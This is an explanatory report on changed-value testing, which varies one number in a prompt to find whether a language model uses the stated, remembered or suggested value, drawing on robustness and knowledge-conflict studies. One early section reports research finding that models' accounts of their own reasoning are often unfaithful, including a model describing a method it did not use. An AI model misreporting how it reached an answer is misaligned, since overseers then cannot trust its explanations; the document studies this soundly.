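# Changing a number in the input to find out which number a language model is using

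## The question and the basic test

People often ask large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, numerical questions about things like doses, mortgage payments and exam problems. When the reply is a number, it is often unclear which numbers went into it. Suppose a student types that g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 5 m/s² and asks how far an object falls from rest in 2 seconds. Ignoring air resistance, the distance is ½gt², where t is the time, so the student's value gives ½ × 5 × 2² = 10 m. But g is about 9.8 m/s² on Earth, and physics textbooks give that figure so often that a model that has learned from them may use it whatever the student typed. Its answer would then be 19.6 m.

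If the student had given g as 9.8, the answer would have been 19.6 m whether the model took g from the question or from memory. A teacher would mark that answer right but couldn't tell where the 9.8 came from. When g is given as 5, the two sources lead to different answers. In a changed-value test, we change one number in the input, keep the rest fixed, and compare the new answer with the old one.

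A g of 5 m/s² is a reasonable value for a physics problem. The mathematics magazine Plus gives 8.69 m/s² for the Earth's gravity at the height of the International Space Station and about 1.62 for the surface of the Moon. A problem in *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) describes a planet where a fall takes exactly twice as long as on Earth, so g there is about 2.45. Physics students routinely work with such values, so a model should use them when they are given.

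In this report, a parameter value is a quantity in the problem, such as a value of g, a speed, or a price. Machine-learning researchers also use "parameters" for the adjustable numbers inside a network, but those are always called weights here.

### Where a number can come from

The student's question has two obvious candidates, 5 and 9.8. In everyday use there are more.

- The prompt, meaning the text that the user sends. A shopper writes that a coat costs £80 and asks for the price after a 15% discount.
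- A document or a tool. The model reads a total off an attached invoice, fetches an exchange rate from the web, or receives a result from a calculator program.
- Memory. The model supplies the number of days in a leap year, which nobody mentioned.
- A suggestion. A user adds "I think it comes to about 30", or pastes in what another AI system answered.
- The model's own calculation. Friends ask how to split a restaurant bill, and the share that each owes appears nowhere in what they typed.

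A value in the prompt, a supplied document or a tool's result counts as a stated number. A number the user suggests is different because it should not determine the answer.

A model may have learned that g is 9.8 and do the multiplication itself, or it may have learned the finished answer, since "2 seconds, 19.6 metres" is the sort of thing that turns up in worked solutions. In both cases, the model is using a remembered number. A model may also remember several values for one quantity. When a physics question leaves out g, the marking scheme in *Using Large Language Model to Solve and Explain Physics Word Problems* (2023) accepts either 9.8 or 10, so a tester has to allow for 20 m as well as 19.6 m. Calculation also overlaps with the other sources, because it needs inputs from them.

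### From prompt to answer

A token is a word or word-fragment that a language model reads and predicts (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). Numbers break into tokens in different ways. In the four models that Merin (2026) examined in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, every digit is its own token, so they write 19 as a 1 and then a 9.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. The values that flow through the layers on a particular input are called activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights, which determine what each layer does to its input, stay the same after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes,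 over billions or trillions of examples. A model "remembers" 9.8 only in the sense that this process has left it with weights that tend to produce 9.8 in the right context.

The network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. When tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can produce different answers. A change in the prompt can also shift the probabilities substantially without changing which answer is most likely.

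Many current models also write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. For the falling object, it might contain the line "½ × 5 × 4 = 10". An experimenter has to check whether that line helped produce the final answer, even though it looks like direct evidence that the model used the student's 5.

Asking the model which number it used may not reveal the answer, because the explanation comes from a further run of the network, with the answer already in the text. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this second computation involves whatever produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a case in which Claude, the company's model, described the schoolbook method for a sum it had done another way. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models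 general-knowledge questions along with a user's suggested answer, and had each model name whatever its answer depended on. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a scale where guessing earns 0.50.

Models' explanations of their own decisions do carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict how a model would decide a slightly different case, such as a patient with a different age, and found that reading the model's explanation removed 11–37% of the prediction errors. Yet 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Explanations therefore help on average, but they are less reliable for finding out whether a model used a particular number in a particular reply. Zhou and colleagues could score the models' reports only because they had a separate way to check what had influenced the answer,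 which was to remove the suggestion and ask again.

### The test in four steps

The changed-value test works in the same spirit, but it replaces a number where they removed a piece of text.

1. List the candidate numbers.
2. Choose a new value for which the candidates predict different answers.
3. Run both prompts, the old and the new.
4. Match the result to a predicted target, the exact answer that should appear if the model uses a given candidate number.

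The second step requires most of the skill. The table gives the targets, in metres, for three versions of the student's question, assuming a classmate has suggested 30 m.

| What the model does | g = 9.8, t = 2 | g = 5, t = 2 | g = 5, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the stated g in ½gt² | 19.6 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Uses a remembered g of 9.8 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 44.1 |
| Uses a remembered g of 10 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
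| Repeats the finished answer to the familiar two-second problem | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Repeats the classmate's suggestion | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Multiplies the two stated numbers | 19.6 | 10 | 15 |

The left-hand column is nearly useless because four of the six rows agree. Changing g to 5 separates the stated number from the remembered one but leaves two ties. A remembered constant and a remembered finished answer both still give 19.6. In the last row, a model that ignored the formula and just multiplied 5 by 2 would also get 10 m, because ½t² equals t when t is 2. A fall of 3 seconds breaks both ties, and using it in both prompts keeps g the only difference between them.

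The targets also have to lie further apart than the marking tolerance. The 2023 physics study counted a final answer as correct if it fell within 5% of the true one. Under that rule a prompt giving g as 10 would be a poor test, because the remembered 9.8 produces an answer only 2% away. A similar trap awaits anyone who looks at probabilities one token at a time. In a model that writes digit by digit, 10 and 19.6 begin with the same token, and the first step of the answer cannot distinguish them. (22.5 and 44.1 do not have this problem.)

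Some new values make the expected answer debatable. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gave well-known constants new values, such as 4.5, 500 and −10 for π, and then asked questions that depend on them. "What is π multiplied by 3?" has a clear answer for each value: 13.5 if the model uses the new value of 4.5, and about 9.42 if it uses the remembered one. But the paper also asked for the Earth's surface area. Changing the value of π does not change the Earth's size, so a model that gives the usual area may have read the new value correctly and taken the question to be about the planet. The falling-object example avoids this problem because g does vary from place to place.

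Running the two prompts is easy as long as nothing else changes between them. Merin made an unusually strict comparison by writing ten copies of each word problem that differ only in the last digit of one number. The copies match token for token everywhere else, so any difference in the activations further along must come from that digit. Written answers need more caution when the software draws tokens at random, because two runs of the same prompt may give different answers. A single run of each prompt is therefore weak evidence. In their removal test, Zhou and colleagues ran the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer and gave it at most once in those four runs. If the model still gave that answer three or four times, they counted the suggestion as having made no difference. If it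 gave the answer twice, they left the case unscored.

The last step is to check whether the new answer matches one of the candidates. If the student changes g from 9.8 to 5 and the answer goes from 19.6 m to 12 m, the change had some effect, but 12 matches none of the candidates, so the source of the number is still unknown. *MatheMagic* (2025) used matching to look for remembered rules. It altered the rules of arithmetic, gave models worked examples of the altered rules, and counted how many answers equalled the result under ordinary arithmetic. Such wrong answers are evidence of a remembered rule if they occur more often than chance would produce them, which the paper also checked. Even an exact match can mislead, because different computations can produce the same number, but it rules out far more possibilities than knowing only whether the answer changed.

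### Changes that should move the answer, and changes that should not

Changing g should change the answer, so this is a sensitivity test. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. For example, the student might add that the object weighs 3 kg and then change that to 8 kg, or write "five metres per second squared" instead of "5 m/s²". Both kinds of test are needed. A model that always replied "10 m" would pass every invariance test, and a model whose answer changed with any change in wording would also change its answer in a sensitivity test.

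Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, drew this distinction formally, with "robustness" as their word for staying put when the correct answer has not changed. One of their templates has Mark with 12 trees in his backyard, planting 13 more, for a total of 25. Replace the numbers with 12 and 18 and the answer should follow, to 30. Replace them with 10 and 15 and it should stay at 25, even though both stated numbers are new. The second kind of change is the cleverer one. A model might get 100 + 100 right because of a familiarity with the number 100, and changes that keep the total fixed expose that sort of dependence on particular numbers. For the falling object, the equivalent is to go from g = 5 and t = 2 to g = 1.25 and t = 4, which still gives 10 m. (That alters two numbers at once, so it is a cousin of the changed-value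 test and not an instance of it.)

They measured the effect in two ways. The simpler one records whether the model's most probable answer changed. The other uses the probabilities themselves. Write P for the probabilities before the change and P′ for those after it, with a the old correct answer and a′ the new one. The score is then

½ [ (P(a) − P′(a)) / P′(a) + (P′(a′) − P(a′)) / P(a′) ].

If the probability of 25 drops from 0.6 to 0.2 and the probability of 30 rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the two terms are 2 and 3, and the score is 2.5. To keep this manageable, the researchers restricted answers to whole numbers from 1 to 300, each of which is a single token in the models they studied.

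Invariance tests often change a problem's wording. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) built 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school-level word problems. Each pair had an original and a variant that changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The paper counted a "flip" whenever a model solved the original and failed the variant. This count leaves out cases where a model failed the original and solved the variant, which are just as inconsistent.

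Reading only the final answer can also hide an effect. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) includes a question about the force needed to keep a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s around a circle of radius 1 m. The correct answer is mv²/r, or 18 newtons. The prompt also gives the temperature of the track's outer wall, which doesn't affect the force, as 9, 18, 27 or 45 °C in four versions of the question. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family incorrectly answered 6 newtons every time. But the probability it gave to the correct answer fell at one temperature, 18 °C, where the irrelevant number matches the correct force. It fell by a factor of about ten (2.30 natural-log units). Someone who compared only the written answers would have concluded that the temperature had no effect. This is one question and one model, and it is odd that including 18 in the prompt made 18 a less likely answer.

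## What a moved or unmoved answer proves

Suppose the student asks about a fall of 3 seconds. The model correctly answers 44.1 m when the question gives g as 9.8, and 22.5 m when it gives g as 5. The second answer is much stronger evidence than the first that the model took g from the question. In the first run, the stated number and the remembered number were both 9.8, and changing the question later doesn't show which of them the model used in that run.

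An unmoved answer is just as inconclusive. If the model had answered 44.1 m to both questions, it might not have used the 5, or it might have taken the 5 for a typo and corrected it.

### The effect of setting a number

In a changed-value test, the tester intervenes on the stated number, which means she sets it herself, regardless of what would normally determine it, and lets the rest of the system respond. Comparing questions that students have already asked is a weaker method. Students who type g = 5 may mostly be asking about other planets, and their questions would then differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides the number. If the tester instead changes the number to 5 in a single question, she knows that everything else in it is the same.

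*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper on the mathematics of causes, defines the total effect of X on Y as P(Yₓ = y), the probability that Y would equal y if someone set X to x. Here X is the stated g and Y is the model's answer. In an invented example, the model answers 22.5 m in 1% of runs when X is 9.8 and in 91% when X is 5. Changing X from 9.8 to 5 therefore raises the probability of that answer by 90 percentage points.

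The effect is "total" because it covers every path from the number to the answer. The 5 might go into the formula, but it might also suggest a different planet or make an arithmetic slip more likely. Stolfo and colleagues isolated the part of this effect that a model ought not to show by changing the numbers while keeping the correct result the same. Davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, gave a different answer after 17% of these changes in problems with two numbers and 87% in problems with three. When a model is this unstable, we should expect its answer to move after almost any change of numbers, so we learn very little from a moved answer.

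An answer that changes to the predicted value is much better evidence than one that merely changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used this stricter standard on lookup puzzles with made-up words. They replaced one step in a model's written working with a new step whose correct final answer they had already worked out, then recorded whether the model gave that answer, kept its old one, or gave something else. With the larger of their two models, 88.2% of 873 edits led to the predicted answer. The rate was 76.9% when they made the change by activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the network into another.

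### Follow, keep or neither

The same three outcomes apply to numbers. Over many problems, a tester can sort the new answers into these three groups and calculate the fraction of problems in each.

- The follow rate, f, is the share of answers that match the target for the new value.
- The keep rate, k, is the share that match the old answer.
- The neither rate, n, is the share that match neither.

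If the two targets differ in every problem, each answer belongs to exactly one group, so f + k + n = 1. The "neither" group is worth examining because it would include answers such as 45 m, which a model would get by using a remembered value of 10 for g.

Studies of conflicts between documents and memory often report only the memorization ratio instead of three separate figures. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) defines this ratio in a way that amounts to k / (k + f), which leaves out n. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 problems. The first follows the new value 45 times (f), keeps the old answer 45 times (k) and does neither 10 times (n). The second follows 10 times, keeps 10 times and does neither 80 times. Both have a ratio of 0.5, although the second model mostly gives answers that neither number explains.

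Using the ratio also assumes that the model had an old answer to keep. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) warns that the ratio cannot distinguish between behaviours when the model may never have known the original answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources* avoided this problem by testing only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change. This filter is sensible, but the resulting rates apply only to those questions.

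### When two routes carry the same number

Suppose the question gives g as 9.8 and the student has attached a data sheet with the same value. A tester deletes the 9.8 from the question, and the answer stays at 44.1 m. This doesn't show that the model wasn't using the question's 9.8, because the data sheet still supplies the value. If she deletes that copy too, the model can use the value it learned in training, and the answer may still be 44.1 m.

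Philosophers have struggled with the same difficulty for decades. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two kinds of case that challenge this idea. In overdetermination, several causes are each enough on their own, as when several assassins shoot the same victim at once. The victim would still have died if any one of them had not fired. In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

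For the student's question, the network might use both the stated 9.8 and the remembered 9.8 to reach 44.1, or it might use the stated one instead of the remembered one. Deleting the stated number leaves the answer at 44.1 in both cases.

Replacing the number works better than deleting it. In a later theory, Lewis said that one event influences another if changing the first in a range of ways would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a major and a sergeant who shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who obey the major when the two give different orders. If the major had kept quiet, the soldiers would still have advanced. But they would have followed a different order from the major, and not one from the sergeant. Similarly, a tester can replace the stated 9.8 with 5, 6.3 and 7.1. Answers of 22.5, 28.35 and 31.95 m would show that the stated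 number takes priority over the remembered one.

She can also give each copy its own value, say 5 in the question and 6.3 on the data sheet. An answer of 22.5 m then suggests that the model used the value in the question, 28.35 m the one on the data sheet, and 44.1 m the one in its memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources* instead replaced every mention of the answer in the documents it supplied, so that no old copy remained.

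These designs solve much of the problem, but a prompt with two values for g contains a contradiction that the original prompt did not. The test therefore shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, but not which it relies on when they agree. Philosophers also deal with a rival cause by holding it fixed. They suppose that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, then ask whether the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. A tester can likewise remove the data sheet before varying the number in the question, but she can't remove what the model has learned by editing the prompt. The closest substitute is to ask about a quantity the model can't have memorised, such as the price of an invented product. Success there shows only that the model can use a stated number when it has no remembered value.

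*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the same ideas to the parts of a neural network. Pre-emption occurs there, since researchers have found components that take over when others are disabled. At the time, nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. If the stated and remembered numbers combine like this, deleting the stated 9.8 would leave the answer at 44.1 m but reduce its probability.

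Mueller also recommends testing in both directions, by disabling a component where it is active and activating it where it is inactive. For a prompt, this means deleting g from a question that states it and adding g to a question that doesn't. Suppose deleting 9.8 changes nothing, while adding "g = 5" moves the answer from 44.1 to 22.5 m. Then a stated number is enough to determine the answer, even though the model can reach 44.1 m without one.

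### When an odd value changes what the model does

Some causes only select a route. A railway lever can send a train down the left or right track, and if both tracks lead to the station, the train arrives either way. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual theories use to solve overdetermination and pre-emption gives the wrong results for switches like this one.

Changing a stated number could change whether the model uses it. Suppose a model gives the familiar 44.1 m from memory whenever g looks normal, and reads g from the question only when it looks unusual. Changing g to 5 moves the answer to 22.5 m, so the tester concludes that the model reads g from the question. It did so in the run with 5, but not in the run with 9.8, which is the one she wanted to understand.

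A model might also do the reverse, using values close to 9.8 and treating distant ones as typing errors, which is sensible if the student types 98. The answer then stays at 44.1 m, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the stated number had no influence, when the model went back to 9.8 because the stated number was so odd. In the ClashEval experiments on supplied documents, models adopted a number less often the further it was from the true one.

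The table gives the answers, in metres, that four imaginary models would produce for a fall of 3 seconds.

| What the model does | g = 9.8 | g = 9.7 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the stated g | 44.1 | 43.65 | 22.5 |
| Always uses a remembered 9.8 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Uses memory if the stated g is within 0.5 of 9.8 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 22.5 |
| Uses memory if the stated g is more than 2 away from 9.8 | 44.1 | 43.65 | 44.1 |

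If the tester tries only g = 5, she can't tell a model that always uses the stated number from one that uses it only when it is unusual, or a model that never uses it from one that corrects only large errors. Testing g = 9.7 as well distinguishes all four.

Testing several sizes of change therefore helps, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. A model might switch to memory only when g is between 9.75 and 9.85. The tester can try smaller and smaller changes, but at exactly 9.8 both routes predict the same answer, so the question can't distinguish them. She has to assume that the model processes 9.8 much as it processes 9.7 and 9.9. This assumption is reasonable for most numbers but weakest for famous ones, because "9.8" appears in this setting far more often than its neighbours in the model's training data.

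Testing in both directions helps here too, if the setting changes along with the number. With the Moon's g of about 1.62, a dropped object falls 7.29 m in 3 seconds. If a question about the Earth gives g as 1.62, a model that uses the stated number answers 7.29 m, and one that uses the remembered number answers 44.1 m. If a question about the Moon gives g as 9.8, the first model answers 44.1 m and the second answers 7.29 m. A model biased towards 9.8 would answer 44.1 m both times, so the pair of questions can distinguish this bias from use of the remembered value for each place.

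The evidence on correction is less direct. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) altered the answers in documents that a model had to read. When a piece of text such as a name replaced a number, the model gave the original number at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. A name is the wrong kind of answer to "how many?", so the model could have been correcting an error. But it also tended to keep its original answer when one number replaced another, which would happen if it simply remembered numbers well. It kept far fewer original answers on questions unlike those in its training, but this is consistent with both explanations, because correcting a mistake from memory also requires remembering the answer.

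The best way to keep the model from treating the changed number as an error is to make that number plausible. If both prompts begin "On a certain planet", a g of 5 is no odder than a g of 9.8. If the answer still doesn't move, it is then more likely that the model didn't use the number. The drawback is that the test now covers questions about unnamed planets, and the student's original question didn't mention one.

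The written working may also show a correction, such as "g should be 9.8". Mueller describes a similar chain of causes, borrowed from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. In our case, the odd 5 leads to the correction, which leads to the answer of 44.1 m, but the answer would also have been 44.1 m if the student had typed 9.8. So even after showing that a number affects the working and that the working affects the answer, the tester has to check separately whether the number affects the answer.

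### When different procedures give the same answers

A model can get from g = 5 to 22.5 m in several ways. It can put 5 and 3 into ½gt². It can find the final speed, 15 m/s, halve it to get the average speed, and multiply by 3 seconds. It can add the distances covered in each second (2.5, 7.5 and 12.5 m). Or it may have learned that the distance in a three-second problem is always 4.5 times g.

Trying more values of g will never separate these procedures, because all four give 4.5g when t is 3. Changing t to 4 reveals a model that still multiplies by 4.5, and changing it to 2.5 can reveal one that works only in whole seconds. But the formula and the average-speed method are the same algebra in a different order, so they give the same answer for every g and t, and final answers alone can't distinguish them.

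In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can narrow it to a single value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is "yes". They searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and for step-by-step procedures that matched its internal states.

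The researchers found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. More than one procedure matched the network's internal states and still predicted the output when they altered those states. A single procedure could also match the states in several places in the network. The researchers had complete access to the inside of each network, while a tester who sees only questions and answers has far less evidence.

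These were toy networks, but larger ones seem to have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found similarly many circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models built for research. Those circuits differed in structure but did the same job, so the result is less worrying than if they had used different procedures.

This is a serious obstacle to finding out how a model calculates, but a smaller one to finding out which number it used, since all four ways of reaching 22.5 m take g from the question. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict what a network will do or help people control it. "The model uses the stated g" can meet that standard without explaining the arithmetic.

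One rival procedure does use a different source, because a model might have stored answers for a few common values of g, such as 9.8, 10 and 1.62, and look them up. Testing values that rarely appear in textbooks, such as 6.83, guards against this. For t = 3, the target answers lie on a straight line that rises by 4.5 m for each extra 1 m/s² of g. If the model's answers stay on that line at several unfamiliar values, they are very hard to explain by lookup.

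### How much the answer would have moved anyway

Models sometimes change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. The noise baseline is the rate at which this happens, and a tester measures it by rerunning the prompt or rewording it.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, showed how much a baseline can alter a conclusion. They took 919 multiple-choice diagnosis questions from medical exams, chosen so that the patient's gender should not matter. When they swapped every gendered word, a model with 8 billion weights changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence of each question and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. The difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% is weak evidence of gender bias.

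A larger model, with 70 billion weights, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after rewording, a gap less likely to arise by chance (p = 0.038). So gender had no detectable effect of its own on the smaller model and a small one on the larger model. In both models, general instability accounted for most of the answers that changed after the gender swap.

Yang and colleagues explain that the problem is hard to avoid because nobody can change a variable in a prompt without also changing some words. Every edit therefore mixes the intended change with an incidental change in the text. The baseline estimates the effect of the incidental change, and it has to reword about as much text as the edit does, because larger rewordings change the model's answers more often. On one yes-or-no medical question, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the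 text rose from 5% to 60%. For the falling object, a suitable baseline for changing one number would be changing one word, such as replacing "fall" with "drop".

Running the same prompt again is a weaker check than rewording it. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues made 24 comparisons on medical cases, altering either the patient's gender or the style of writing. In 14 of them, the answers changed more than repeated sampling could explain, but only two of those 14 changes also exceeded the rewording baseline. They used different statistics for the two checks, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a tester who only resamples may mistake sensitivity to wording for sensitivity to a number. If the software always picks the most likely token, resampling is uninformative because it normally gives the same answer every time.

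A strict baseline could hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked that theirs did not. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The two models they used for this check changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far above the baseline. As an invariance test on a number, they then added one year to the patient's age (from 28 to 29, for example) and asked the same question. The added year had almost no effect. Of five measures on the smaller model, one barely reached significance (p = 0.046).

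Rewording can change the meaning, especially in medical text, which makes the baseline too high. A result that doesn't beat the baseline is therefore inconclusive, because the number may have a real effect that is smaller than the effect of rewording.

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 falling-object problems with g = 9.8. She then runs each problem twice more, once with g changed to 5 and once with g still 9.8 but a word changed.

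| | Answer changed | Answer matched the target for g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| g changed to 5 | 90% | 82% |
| One word changed | 12% | 0.5% |
| Difference | 78 points | 81.5 points |

The baseline removes 12 points from the first column and almost nothing from the second, because a stray answer hardly ever equals the new target. This practical advantage of predicted targets largely disappears in multiple-choice tests, because with four options a random change of answer would match any particular wrong option about one time in three.

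Subtraction is slightly crude because some answers would have changed for both reasons. If the two influences were independent, the share of unchanged answers would be 0.88 × (1 − e), where e is the effect of the number. The observed share of 0.10 gives e ≈ 0.89, compared with 0.78 from subtraction.

The baseline matters most in invariance tests, where there is no new target to match. Suppose the tester also changes the object's mass, which should have no effect, and 15% of the answers change. The difference from rewording is 3 points. If the two rates came from separate sets of 200 problems, the standard error of the difference would be

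√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.034,

which gives a 95% interval from about −4 to +10 points. The mass might have a modest effect or none. Reducing the margin to 3 points either way would take about 1,000 problems in each set. Using the same problems for both edits, as Yang and colleagues did, usually gives a narrower margin for the same amount of work.

### Choosing the values and scoring the answers

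Some of the noise comes from the new value. In a model that reads one digit at a time, replacing "9.8" with "5" removes two tokens, so everything after the number moves up two places. Changing 9.8 to 6.3 avoids this, which is also why Merin's word problems differed in only one digit. The new value should be about as plausible as the old one, so that the model is less likely to correct it, and about as easy to calculate with. If the new calculation is much harder, the model will make more arithmetic mistakes, and the neither rate will rise even if the model took the right number from the question.

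Small changes need precise scoring. The target is 44.1 m for g = 9.8 and 43.65 m for g = 9.7. Both round to 44, and a 5% tolerance can't separate them. The tester should ask for two decimal places and decide before the run which forms of the answer to accept, including whether to accept other units.

Answer probabilities can reveal an effect that the final answers hide, as they did for the wall-temperature question in *Confidence Without Cause*, and they can also show its direction. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But the probabilities showed a consistent bias: making the person female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. The model usually gave one answer such a high probability that a shift of this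 size didn't change its choice.

Measuring probabilities and counting changed answers can lead to different conclusions. Stolfo and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. When they measured probabilities, changes that altered the correct result had about 30 and 1,000 times the effect of changes that preserved it. By this measure, both models responded mainly to the changes that mattered. But when the researchers counted changed answers, the two kinds of change had almost the same effect. Part of the difference arises because the probability score divides by the new answer's earlier probability. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as a 99-fold increase, although the model would still almost never give that answer. A tester who reports a ratio should therefore also report the probabilities themselves.

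Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so testers of those models have to estimate them by running the same prompt many times. This works for large shifts but can miss small ones. If the probability of 44.1 m falls from 99.9% to 99%, a hundred runs will contain about one different answer, which is too few to show that anything has changed.

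## Experiments that change the numbers in familiar problems

In one problem from GSM8K, the collection of school word problems mentioned earlier, Fabian buys 5 kg of apples at $2 a kilogram and 3 packs of sugar, each $1 cheaper than a kilogram of apples. The correct total is $13. GSM8K's questions and worked solutions are public, so a model may have learned from them in training. If the model answers $13, it may have worked out the total or remembered it.

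To tell these apart, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, turned questions like this one into templates by replacing the numbers with letters. In this template, Fabian buys x kg of apples at $z a kilogram and y packs of sugar, each $p cheaper than a kilogram of apples, and pays xz + (z − p)y. The researchers then drew new values at random, under conditions that keep the problem sensible. Here z must be greater than p so that the sugar has a positive price.

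Suppose the changed problem has Fabian buy 47 kg at $38 per kilogram and 56 packs of sugar, each $9 cheaper than a kilogram. The correct total is 47 × 38 + 29 × 56 = $3,410. A model that reuses the memorized final answer would output $13, while one that reuses only the $1 price of sugar from the original solution would output 47 × 38 + 1 × 56 = $1,842.

Templates usually change every number at once, so they can't show which stated number a model used. They are better at revealing a remembered answer, but only if the study counts how often the model gives the old answer. Most studies report only accuracy, which is the follow rate from the previous section. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the drop could come from old answers or new mistakes, which have different explanations.

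### Changing the numbers while keeping the result

Stolfo and colleagues began with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow between two things means that changing the first can change the second. A word problem with two numbers has a wording, an operation (such as multiplication) and the two numbers, called operands. The operation and the operands determine the correct result. If a solver works properly, the parts of the problem can affect its answer only through that result. The researchers offer this as a reasonable standard and don't claim to know how people do arithmetic.

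In a language model, the operands might also affect the answer directly, if the model favours certain numbers. The wording might too, if the model associates certain stories with certain replies. Experimenters can't set the correct result directly, but they can choose new operands that either change it or preserve it, as with Mark's trees earlier. Stolfo and colleagues specified what each kind of edit changes and what it keeps, as these examples from their paper show.

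| What changes | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operands and result | 87 candies shared among 29 friends becomes 35 among 5 | 3 becomes 7 |
| Operands only | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each becomes 65 with 2 each | stays 130 |
| Wording only | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts becomes 6 ride tickets for each of 17 friends | stays 102 |
| Wording, operation and result | 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles has, becomes 23 pounds of shells plus 6 more | 17 becomes 29 |

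They couldn't change the operation without also changing some words, so they estimated the operation's influence by comparing the last two rows. They used 437 templates with two operands and rewrote each question as an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is", so that the next token would be the answer.

Some models were inconsistent even when only the operands changed. On addition problems, the probability GPT-J gave to the correct total varied noticeably with the two numbers being added.

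Suppose a model correctly answers 130 for the school with 13 buildings, then answers 65 when the school has 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each. It may have copied the 65 from the question instead of multiplying, but it didn't repeat a memorised 130. If it had, it would have been right, because the edit doesn't change the correct answer. Detecting a memorised answer therefore requires new numbers that change the result.

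Across all two-operand templates, Davinci-003 changed its answer about 84 percentage points more often when new operands changed the result than when they preserved it. For LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the gap was 9 points. The smallest model, a compressed GPT-2, tended to favour round totals such as 10, 20 and 30 whatever the operands were, which is a bias learned in training rather than a memory of any particular problem.

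The study was designed to measure robustness and doesn't settle the question of recall. It assumes that the models had not seen the problems before, which the paper lists as a limitation. Its probability score includes the probability the old answer retains after the change, but combines this with the rise in the new answer's probability, so the score doesn't give a keep rate.

### GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known template study, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. They checked that the original values fitted each template and gave the original answer, read ten variants per template by hand, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models could solve. They then tested 25 models, which wrote out their working. The table gives some of the accuracies.

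| Model | Original 100 questions | Average over variants |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

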